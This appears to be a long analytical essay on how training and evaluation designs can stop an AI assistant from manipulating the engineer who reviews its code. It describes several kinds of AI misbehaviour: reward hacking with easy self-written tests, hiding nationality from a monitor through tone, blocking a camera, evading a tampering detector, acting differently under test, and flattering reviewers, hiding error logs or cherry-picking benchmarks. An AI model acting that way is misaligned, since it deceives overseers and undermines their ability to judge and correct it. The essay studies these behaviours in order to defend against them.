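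The weak point is the assumption that influence shifts every score equally, which Uesato and colleagues call too strong for many real settings. The exception they name is *self-aggrandizing* actions, which raise the score specifically when someone asks about that same action. A cover note with selected benchmarks (d) is such an action because it makes only its own patch look good. Mara also has to read a note to score it, so the note could influence her. Reading a description by someone she trusts, such as "the assistant would show four of twelve results", would protect her better than reading the note itself.

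### Cutting the path through the overseer

Farquhar and colleagues show that several of these designs are versions of one idea, which they call a *path-specific objective*. Designers mark part of the world as delicate and reward the system only for effects that do not pass through that part. To calculate this reward, they simulate each action's results while holding the delicate part at the value it would have had without the action.

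In the paper's illustration, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him. If the designers mark his position as delicate, the agent calculates its reward as though he will stay there whatever it does. Pushing him then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path. If he ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path, because the design only prevents it from using him as a means.

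Designers can get the value that the delicate part "would have had anyway" by simulating a harmless policy, applying a rule about how people usually change, or using its value at the start. Each choice requires assumptions about events that nobody observed. Farquhar and colleagues note that for plans of more than one step, experiments alone can't isolate the effect along a single path. Designers therefore need a simulator they trust, which nobody has for Mara.

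They also have to decide which part of her is delicate. If all her beliefs and preferences are delicate, the assistant gets no reward for pointing out the failing test, teaching her to read traces or clarifying her instruction, because all three work by changing what she believes. If only her preferences are delicate, it gets no reward for arguing her out of wanting readable code, but it still gets rewarded for showing her selected benchmarks and hiding an error log. They can use the diagram to enforce a line between belief and preference, but not to decide where that line goes.

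### Looking one step ahead

Some influence takes time to pay off, as when an assistant flatters a reviewer for a month so that she will wave through a bad patch later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the reward for such plans. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The system maximizes its reward for the current step only, and the overseer supplies the foresight:

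reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's estimate of the step's future usefulness

Ordinary training rewards a step if good results follow, whether or not anyone understands why, whereas MONA rewards it only if the overseer expects good results. Under MONA, a month of flattery therefore earns no reward unless the overseer can be persuaded, at each step, that flattery is useful.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same feedback for both.

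In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but nobody checked that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model wrote correct but trivially easy tests, then programs that passed them and failed a better set. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. An engineer like Mara is in a similar position whenever she relies on tests the assistant wrote.

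In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on them from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances as showing a very low debt-to-income ratio, and warned that an English applicant with identical finances had "very little disposable income". The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

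The last setting was a grid where an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the run once it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and scored twice, while the fully short-sighted agent did not.

The approval must not depend on what actually happens next. When the researchers based approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made from each rewritten application, the coded summaries came back, because the frozen copy also responded to tone.

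MONA does not prevent tricks that work in a single step, as Farquhar and colleagues stress. The system still has an incentive to make the approver think well of its current action, so selected benchmarks, a confident tone, flattery, a hidden log or a one-sided argument can win approval within one review. MONA also keeps a system from learning a brilliant strategy that the overseer would have taken for a blunder, such as the 37th move in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Likewise, Mara's assistant gets credit for the lesson in traces only if she can foresee its value. In 2025 the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, which they thought ordinary monitoring could still handle.

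### Waiting for the consequences

A training design that rewards only some kinds of influence needs a way to tell them from the rest, and one obvious way is to check what happens afterwards. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) collects ratings after people have seen the results of the advice they received. Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the adviser can inflate that prediction. On this account, an adviser tampers with the feedback by raising expectations that the results won't meet.

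Liang and colleagues used simulated customers because letting real people suffer the results of bad advice would be slow and sometimes unethical. One language model advised on purchases. Another played the customer, chose a product, learned whether it met the customer's requirement, and only then gave feedback. For comparison, they trained a model on feedback given before the outcome was known.

They then tested both trained models with 200 people. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. They asked the chatbot about the available products and then decided whether to buy.

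| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

People were equally happy with the two chatbots until they learned what they had bought. A company that collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. The study used just ten shopping scenarios, and it was clear whether a product met each requirement, so people's judgments in hindsight were unusually reliable.

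The same reversal is easy to produce in Mara's case. Suppose the assistant submits 100 patches, of which 70 are sound. It can report every failed run, or it can hide failures. The figures are invented:

| | Candid report | Misleading report |
|---|---|---|
| Sound patches that Mara approves | 65 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Faulty patches that Mara approves | 5 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Approval reward: 1 point per approval | 70 | 92 |
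| Hindsight reward: 1 point if an approved patch works, −1 if it fails | 60 | 44 |
| Audited reward: 1 point per correct verdict, on ten patches chosen at random | 9.0 | 7.4 |

Training on approvals favours the misleading report by 22 points. Both of the other rewards favour candour.

Feedback given in hindsight has two limits. When Mara rejects a patch, she never finds out whether it would have worked, so the assistant gets no reward for pointing out the failing test in (a). The assistant must also be unable to alter the later evidence. If it can disguise more than eight of the 24 failures as successes, for example by suppressing error messages in the live system, the misleading report again gets the higher reward.

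Farquhar and colleagues object to hindsight for a similar reason in their work on MONA. Once reward depends on results, a system can be rewarded for plans that nobody understands, including plans that affect how the results look. They would rather keep results out of the feedback and deal with one-step tricks by other means. Liang and colleagues answer that simulated outcomes come from a model that needn't see the conversation, so the assistant can't distort them directly. But the assistant can still influence the simulated customer who acts on its advice, and the coded loan summaries worked by influencing a similar stand-in. Hindsight seems the better choice for short tasks with clear results, and MONA for long ones where a system has many chances to interfere.

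Neither helps much with the argument for speed, because even a month later Mara would rate it by the standards it gave her.

### Paying for accuracy on audited work

An employer who doesn't want to wait can have experts thoroughly check a random sample of patches. The employer then rewards the assistant when Mara's verdicts on those patches are right, which applies the accuracy account directly. The assistant gets more reward for showing her the failing test and teaching her to read traces, and less for flattering her or hiding the log.

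Audits are expensive, so the employer might keep awarding one point per approval and add a penalty for each faulty approval that an audit uncovers. In the table, misleading reports bring 22 extra approvals and 19 extra faulty ones. If auditors check 5% of patches, they will find about one of those 19, so the penalty has to exceed 23 points for candour to earn the higher score. If they check 20%, a six-point penalty is enough. Either way, the assistant must not be able to tell which patches the auditors will pick, or it will be candid only about those.

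Like any test that measures only accuracy, this reward permits the exaggerated warning (i). It also favours persuading Mara to defer to the assistant when the assistant is the better judge. The employer can weaken that incentive by auditing mainly patches where the assistant was wrong.

### Charging for changes of preference

For preferences, designers can build the penalty that Harms suggested into the reward, subtracting points when the system moves someone away from a baseline:

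reward = approval score − λ × distance between her preferences and the baseline

The number λ sets how heavily influence is penalized. The argument for speed raised Mara's score for the fast patch by three points and lowered her score for the other patch by three. If the assistant has only the fast patch to offer, arguing for speed gains it three points but shifts her preferences by a total of six, so the penalty exceeds the gain whenever λ is above one half.

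Penalizing changes to the delicate state goes further than removing the incentive to cause them. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish their path-specific agent, which ignores what it could gain by changing that state, from methods that discourage changes to it for any reason. A penalty also covers accidental changes. These mattered in the recommender simulation, where users' tastes drifted even though the system had no incentive to change them.

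But the penalty is the same whether the argument was fair or unfair, and whether or not Mara asked for it. It doesn't apply when the assistant selects benchmarks or hides a log, because neither changes her preferences. And someone has to measure those preferences, presumably by asking her, so the assistant could avoid the penalty by influencing her answers.

### Rules in writing

AI companies also write down what their models may do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In a summary of an earlier version, OpenAI said its models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda". Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the platform-level rules, which have the highest authority in the Spec. They include a rule against facilitating the targeted manipulation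 of political views. Most of the Spec consists of guidelines that developers and users can override.

The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 comes closer to a definition. It allows the model to change people's minds through evidence, demonstrations, good arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. It forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. It also treats it as a warning sign if the model would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone.

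OpenAI's phrase concerns the influencer's aim, while Anthropic's text concerns both the quality of the reasons and the willingness to disclose. Both count against flattering Mara. The argument for speed is harder to judge, because some readers might see an agenda in any argument that favours the assistant's own patch, while others might see only a good argument. A confident tone (e) could be acceptable under either document.

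A rule affects training only through a judgment of whether an answer follows it. In constitutional AI, a language model criticises and compares answers according to written principles. Developers fit a reward model to these comparisons and use it to train the assistant, much as they would with comparisons from human raters. The rule against manipulation therefore influences the assistant as part of a score that also reflects helpfulness and whatever else the judge assesses.

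Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, argues that a single learned score can't guarantee that honesty takes priority over usefulness when the two conflict. He proposes five separate scores that reward, in order of priority, deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The truth score is +1 if everything the system says is true and −1 otherwise. A lie therefore lowers the combined score by twice the weight on truthfulness, and Nayebi sets that weight so high that no gain in the two lower-priority scores could make up for it.

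This excludes the false warning (i), no matter how many faults it would help Mara catch. It allows the four true benchmarks (d). Hiding the error log (g) involves no statement, so only the score for irreversible effects could count against it. Nayebi proves that if developers have to learn the five scores from examples, violations stay rare as long as the learned scores are accurate enough. His proof for a single decision assumes that they are accurate in every situation the system could bring about. He accepts that the risk of reward hacking now depends on the quality of the evaluation.

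The table compares the designs. "Wrongly blocks" includes good influence that a design merely leaves unrewarded.

| Design | What it treats as tampering | What it needs | Wrongly blocks | Wrongly lets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current reward function | Changing the future judge | A sound judge today | (b), if the system protects its reward function | (e), (f) and (g), if they already fool the judge |
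| Fixed target | Making feedback less informative | A correct model of the overseer | A real change of mind in (h) | (i) |
| Harmless reference policy | Moving feedback away from the reference | A good choice of reference | (a), (b) and (c), if the reference is silence | Anything the reference includes, such as (e) |
| Decoupled approval | Earning credit by changing the judge | Influence that shifts all scores equally | Later benefits of (b) that she doesn't foresee | (d) and (e) |
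| Path-specific objective | Using her mind as a means | A line between delicate and other states, and a simulator | (a), (b) and (c), if beliefs are delicate | (d) and (g), if only preferences are |
| MONA | Plans whose value she can't see | Steps small enough for her to judge | (b), if she can't foresee its value | (d) to (h), within one review |
| Hindsight | Raising false expectations | Outcomes out of the system's reach | (a), when she rejects the patch | An unfair version of (h) |
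| Audited accuracy | Making her less accurate | Known answers and unpredictable audits | (c), where it concerns what she wants | (i), and persuading her to defer |
| Preference penalty | Moving her from a baseline | A measure of her preferences | A fair version of (h) | (d) and (g) |
| Written rules | Forbidden aims or methods | A judge who applies them well | A fair version of (h), if the judge sees an agenda | (e), and subtle forms of (d) |

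### The judge of manipulation is also a sensor

Several of these designs require someone to recognise manipulation, and at the scale of modern training, another model will usually do this. The assistant's output influences that model's verdict, which in turn affects the assistant's reward. The employer then has to protect the judge model from manipulation instead of Mara.

Uesato and colleagues saw this happen in their simulator. They trained a neural network to detect tampering from labelled examples, used its estimated probability of tampering as a penalty, and stopped any run in which that estimate exceeded 50%. The detector caught every case of tampering by a separate agent that had learned to tamper. But when they trained a new agent with the detector in its reward, that agent learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, nudging each a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of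 runs, no better than without a detector, and in 46% of runs it did so without setting the detector off.

Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. Similarly, training an assistant against a detector that misses one compliment in ten teaches the assistant to give the compliments the detector misses.

A learned judge may also learn the wrong thing from the start. If people label examples of manipulation, the simplest way to match their labels is to predict what people would call manipulation. A judge that does this will miss the same damage to Mara's judgment that the labellers miss. *Eliciting latent knowledge* raises the same concern about researchers who search a network for its representation of whether the diamond is in the vault. They might instead find its representation of whether a *person*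 thinks the diamond is there. Sending a guard to look doesn't fully solve the problem, because the guard is one more sensor. In the paper's worst case, the system incapacitates the guard and writes his report itself.

One reply is that every measuring instrument faces this regress. A laboratory checks its thermometer against a better one, and that one against another, until it reaches something like ice water, whose temperature doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. For questions of fact, thoroughly audited patches can serve as that fixed reference. The judge only has to be harder to fool than Mara, not immune to influence. This is achievable because it can read the complete logs, take as long as it needs, and compare hundreds of notes to different reviewers. The assistant's compliments also aren't addressed to the judge, though training will eventually adapt them to it if they affect the score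 it gives.

A stronger reply is to combine detection with a design that gives the system nothing to gain from evading detection. Uesato and colleagues also added their detector to an agent whose feedback was out of its reach. Tampering fell from 6% of runs to 2%, with almost no loss of performance. Both experiments used the same detector, which could discourage an agent that knocked into the blocks by accident but not one that benefited from moving them. This suggests using decoupled approval or short-sighted training to remove as much of the incentive as possible, and leaving the judge to deal with what remains.

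Developers can also keep some evaluators out of the reward. *Eliciting latent knowledge* suggests training some evaluators on data the system has never seen, so that it can't reliably predict what they will notice. This works only as long as their verdicts aren't fed back into training. If developers keep adjusting the system until these evaluators are satisfied, the evaluators gradually become part of the reward.

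An audited answer won't end the regress for the argument about speed, but Mara can decide beforehand to hear the best case for each kind of code, at equal length. Her employer could then reward the assistant for presenting both cases well, and by the same amount whichever patch she chooses. Someone would still have to judge whether the two cases were equally good, and the assistant might learn to please that person, but it would no longer be rewarded for changing what Mara wants.

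## Turning the distinction into an evaluation test

Whatever reward Mara's employer chooses for training, he will want to test the finished assistant before he relies on her approvals. He could measure how often it uses manipulative techniques, how much it changes people's judgments, or whether it changes them for the worse. An assistant can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. If it compliments Mara and she ignores the compliment, it has used a technique without changing her judgment. Pointing out the failing test in (a) changes her verdict for the better. The four selected benchmarks in (d) can mislead her without the guilt, threats or false urgency that a list of techniques would include.

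### Techniques and their effects

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. It defines manipulation as influence that circumvents or weakens a person's ability to reason, so it mainly assumes the bypassing account. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. The instructions told the model to use manipulative techniques with some participants, and with others gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. A comparison group read one-sided cards instead. Everyone rated their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after, then chose whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

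An AI judge searched the policy conversations for eight manipulation techniques, such as appeals to guilt and false promises. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when the model had only a goal. Yet the two versions usually changed people's minds about equally often. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with smaller changes of opinion, while maligning other groups and making people doubt their surroundings were correlated with larger ones. These correlations don't show that the techniques caused the differences, since a model might appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting.

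The effects also varied by subject and country. The model was most persuasive about investments and least persuasive about supplements, and results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. An employer can't assume that a result about investors will hold for code reviewers. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" because it counts every change towards the model's side, including changes people made for good reasons. Their design doesn't establish whether anyone's new opinion was worse than the old one.

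*CogManip* (Yue, Yan et al., 2026) tests 13 models on simulated users. It defines manipulation as strategic, covert influence that interferes with or bypasses deliberation, a definition that combines several of the philosophical accounts. In each of 1,000 scenarios, GPT-4o plays a user with particular vulnerabilities who asks for help with something, such as a purchase or a career decision. The tested model has a hidden objective and four turns to pursue it. An AI judge then scores the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, including fabrication, false urgency and emotional blackmail. The judge also checks the tested model's private reasoning for signs of strategic intent.

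The longer conversations showed patterns that a test of single replies would miss. Models tended to obscure the issue early, fabricate in the middle and apply emotional pressure late. The simulated user also resisted much less when manipulation scores were higher, with a correlation of −0.89 across averages for each model and type of scenario. But GPT-4o was both the simulated user and the judge, so the correlation may reflect how GPT-4o expects manipulation to work more than how people respond to it.

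The relationship nearly disappears among real people. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conversations the model had a hidden harmful or helpful aim, and in some it tailored its advice to the person. Their taxonomy, PUPPET, identifies manipulation by how hidden the influence is, which weaknesses it exploits and how closely it targets the individual. They separately judge whether the influence was wrong, partly by whose interests it served. The taxonomy is close to Susser and colleagues' account of manipulation as hidden influence.

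Participants rated a relevant belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Shen and colleagues then applied nine automated scores from earlier work on manipulation and persuasion. Eight had no detectable relationship with how far beliefs moved. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. Language models that read the conversation and predicted the change directly did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, but the best model's typical error was about 20 points, hardly better than the 22 points from predicting the average change for everyone. A low score for manipulative techniques is therefore poor evidence that an assistant has little influence.

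Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, tried to judge whether changes in opinion were for the better on questions without a known answer. They compared the changes with the results of deliberative polls, in which a representative group of citizens reads balanced material, questions competing experts and discusses a policy before voting on it again. The study covered 65 proposals from those polls, and 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six AI models. Average opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the polls, but there was no such relationship in a comparison group that talked to the models about travel.

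This standard resembles the baseline of what a person would conclude after reflecting in good conditions, but it uses the conclusions of real groups. Matching it doesn't prove that a model's influence is good, since the model could move people in the same direction by worse means. The polls also brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, which the AI conversations did not. Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to match the polls.

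| Study | Whose judgment | Techniques | Change | Change for the worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | People considering policies, investments and supplements | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yue and colleagues | Simulated advice seekers | Yes | Simulated only | No |
| Shen and colleagues | Advice seekers | Yes, with existing detectors | Yes | Only by whether the hidden aim was harmful |
| Hewitt and colleagues | People considering policies | No | Yes | By comparison with deliberative polls |

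None of these studies put people in Mara's position, judging an AI system's work for its developers.

### People who judge an AI system's answers

The closest experiments come from research on trust and explanations, which seldom uses the word "manipulation". Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people 30 questions with known answers, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Each person then discussed five of them with an adviser that had instructions to argue for a particular answer. In the last discussion the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and in three of the four experiments it was right about half the time. The table gives results from two of those three:

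| Adviser | Participants' initial confidence | Persuaded when the adviser was right | Persuaded when the adviser was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 21% | 76% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 78% | 63% |
| Another participant | 90% | 65% | 33% |

When people had little idea of the answer, GPT-4.5 persuaded them of false claims at least as easily as true ones. Human advisers, by contrast, were clearly more persuasive when they argued for true claims. GPT-5 had a smaller advantage with true claims, which could be due to chance, as could the difference between its advantage and that of the human advisers. Across the experiments, flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion.

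Mara's position is similar, except that she approves work instead of answering physics questions. The 2026 experiment in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* is even closer to her position. People judged whether an AI system's answers were correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. The researchers measured *false trust*, the share of approved answers that were wrong. Half of the answers were right, and the share that people approved was closest to half when they saw reasons both for and against each answer.

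Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, measure the same problem from the assistant's side. They compare what an assistant earns by arguing for the true answer with what it earns by arguing for the false one:

agent score difference = log(judge's belief in the true answer after hearing it defended) − log(judge's belief in the false answer after hearing it defended)

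If the judge gives these answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29, so the assistant has a slight incentive to be honest. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues prefer this measure to the judge's accuracy because a judge who believes everything will look accurate as long as the assistant is usually honest. In a small trial with 100 arithmetic problems and an AI judge, debate gave truth the largest advantage. Truth had a smaller advantage when the judge could question a single adviser than when there was no adviser.

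### One test from each account

Each account of illegitimate influence implies a different test. An employer would adjust the pass marks in this table according to how much damage he can tolerate.

| What the account requires | Procedure | Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only good reasons should persuade | Show reviewers sound and faulty patches, with and without the assistant's notes | Change in how well reviewers tell the two apart | A clear gain, with no rise in approvals of faulty patches |
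| Influence should survive disclosure | Reveal how the note influences reviewers and why, then ask for a new verdict | Share of the extra approvals that remains | At least 80% for sound patches |
| Influence should not rely on mistakes or pressure | A week later, give the reviewer the full evidence and an hour to judge the patch again | Reversed approvals, compared with those of reviewers who had no note | At most five percentage points more |
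| Preferences should stay near the inaction baseline | Compare reviewers who read the note with others who saw only the work | Difference in average preference scores | At most half a point out of ten |
| Teaching should improve later judgment | After several weeks, give reviewers new patches without notes | Faults caught in the assistant's patches and in other patches | A gain overall and no loss on either kind |

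*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment similar to the disclosure test. In it, 488 people sought advice from a model with a harmful hidden aim. For about half of them, the chat window began labelling manipulative techniques after the model's third reply and explained the aim behind them. This group's beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the hidden aim on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for the others, so about a fifth of the effect remained.

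But all the participants talked to a manipulative model, so the result may partly reflect general distrust. Mara's employer should therefore also test sound explanations, paired with an equally accurate account of why the assistant wrote them. He would also need a way to identify the techniques. Smith and colleagues took their labels from the manipulative model's own plan, because an AI classifier's labels showed little agreement with those of human annotators. The employer could instead remove features such as compliments from the notes, one at a time, and see whether approvals fall.

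Having reviewers judge the work again later is a good way to detect pressure. If Mara approved a patch only because the assistant kept resubmitting it, that pressure is gone a week later. People also change their minds without outside influence, so the test needs a comparison group. If reviewers reverse 8% of the approvals they gave without a note and 25% of those they gave with one, the note accounts for the extra 17 percentage points. Reviewers also need the evidence the assistant left out, such as the other eight speed tests, because more time with the same four results would not reveal what was missing.

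A comparison with people who saw only the work measures how large an influence was, but not whether it was fair. An assistant that clarifies what Mara asked for could fail this test because she now knows which question she is answering. The comparison is therefore most useful for finding notes to examine more closely.

The teaching test needs a comparison group of reviewers who work the same weeks without the assistant, because practice alone may improve them. The employer should also count the assistant's own faults separately, in case its lessons left them out.

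### A design for the first test

Suppose Mara's employer takes 120 patches from the assistant's ordinary work, along with the notes it wrote for them. Auditors have found that 60 are sound and 60 are faulty. Each of 60 engineers judges ten sound patches and ten faulty ones, with notes attached to five of each. Each patch gets ten verdicts, five with its note and five without, and no engineer judges the same patch twice.

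The engineers receive a bonus for correct verdicts but don't learn which ones were correct until the end. Immediate feedback would make the test unlike Mara's job, where she may hear about a fault only weeks later. Immediate feedback also has a large effect on persuasion. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, GPT-4.5 persuaded 61% of people on the last question after they had learned that it was wrong on all four earlier ones. Without feedback, it persuaded 89%, about the same as an adviser that had been right every time.

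The faulty patches should include some that nearly work. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (a 2026 study of people reporting illegal content with AI help) found that the AI system's near misses reduced people's accuracy more than its other errors did.

These invented results illustrate what different patterns would mean. Discrimination (d′) again measures how well reviewers tell sound work from faulty work.

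| Result | Sound patches approved | Faulty patches approved | Discrimination (d′) | Share of approvals that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without notes | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 30% |
| Notes help reviewers judge | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 20% |
| Notes make reviewers lenient | 85% | 50% | 1.04 | 37% |
| Notes hide faults | 75% | 55% | 0.55 | 42% |
| Notes make reviewers suspicious | 50% | 15% | 1.04 | 23% |

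Flattery or a uniformly confident tone would probably produce the lenient pattern. Hiding error logs would produce the pattern in the fourth row, because it mainly helps faulty patches. The false-trust measure in the last column improves when reviewers become suspicious, even though they are no better at telling good patches from bad, so the employer shouldn't use that measure alone.

Experiments differ on whether an AI system's explanations help people judge its answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI system that was right 60% of the time. Those who read its explanations accepted 89.2% of its correct answers and answered correctly on 47.5% of the questions it got wrong. Overall, they were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the system's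 answers. But *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people rely more on an AI system without making them more accurate. An employer therefore has to test whether his own assistant's notes help or harm his judgment.

The number of judgments needed depends on the smallest change worth detecting. Suppose there are n independent judgments in each of the four groups, which are sound and faulty patches with and without notes. At the approval rates in the first two rows, the variance of the estimated change in d′ is about 7.6/n. For an 80% chance of detecting a change of size Δ at the usual 5% significance level, the employer needs

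n = 7.85 × 7.6 / Δ²

The helpful notes raise d′ by 0.63, which gives n ≈ 150, or 600 judgments in total. But verdicts by the same engineer or on the same patch tend to be alike, so each adds less information than an independent one would. Doubling the total is a reasonable allowance for this, and gives the design's 1,200 judgments, which would take 200 hours at ten minutes each.

Showing that notes do no harm would take far more work. Suppose the employer would tolerate a fall in d′ of 0.2, which would reduce correct verdicts from 70% to about 66%. If the notes have no effect, ruling out a larger fall would take about 11,000 judgments with the same allowance. If a small test finds no significant harm, he should not treat that as a pass, because a small test would probably miss moderate harm.

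The test uses notes the assistant wrote for its own patches, so it measures how the assistant normally behaves. The employer could also instruct the assistant to defend patches it knows are faulty, much as Jones and colleagues assigned answers to their advisers. This would show how badly the assistant could mislead his engineers. A bad result would be a reason to give them better tools, even if the assistant's ordinary notes are honest.

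Judgments are much cheaper to collect if the overseer is an AI model. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) uses almost the same design on AI judges, with 84 correct and 96 incorrect answers to questions about images. The judges see the answers with no explanation, an ordinary explanation or a deliberately persuasive one.

### Where the tests can mislead

An employer might want to replace his 60 engineers with simulated ones. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared simulated participants with the people they were meant to match. None of the models reproduced people's initial opinions, and their simulated changes of opinion also differed significantly from people's. When the researchers gave the models people's real initial opinions, some models' changes no longer differed significantly.

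Simulated reviewers may therefore be useful for choosing which notes to test on people, once the employer has checked the simulated verdicts against real ones. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) makes this kind of check, comparing models' judgments with changes of mind that people themselves confirmed. The employer should check the simulation's accuracy on sound and faulty patches separately, because it could predict the overall approval rate well but fail to predict that people wrongly approve a particular kind of faulty patch.

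The assistant may also recognise that it is being tested. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model might then behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it concludes nothing in a simulation has real consequences. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of AI models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model remarked so often on being tested.

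It is less clear how much of the change in behaviour such suspicion causes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had little effect on the answers of open-weight models. But a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. The design with 120 patches largely avoids this problem, because the assistant wrote its notes during ordinary work, before anyone had chosen them for a test. The version in which the assistant defends assigned patches does not avoid it.

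The auditors should work without the notes. Otherwise, a note that led both the auditors and the engineers to miss the same fault would seem helpful. The employer should also correct the labels when faults appear later.

Preferences have no correct label, so the employer could instead have the assistant argue for fast code to 50 engineers and for readable code to another 50. If the two groups' preferences differ by three points out of ten, an engineer's stated preference depends heavily on which patch the assistant wrote. That would be a reason for the employer not to treat the preference as independent support for the patch, although it wouldn't show that either argument was unfair.

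Some legitimate changes will still look like failures. Suppose the assistant truthfully tells the engineers that nine in ten of its past patches were sound. They would reasonably become more lenient, but half the patches in the test are faulty, so the results would look like the effect of flattery. The employer can tell the two apart by repeating the test with notes that report a poor record. Engineers responding to the record should become stricter, whereas a compliment would make them lenient whatever the record.
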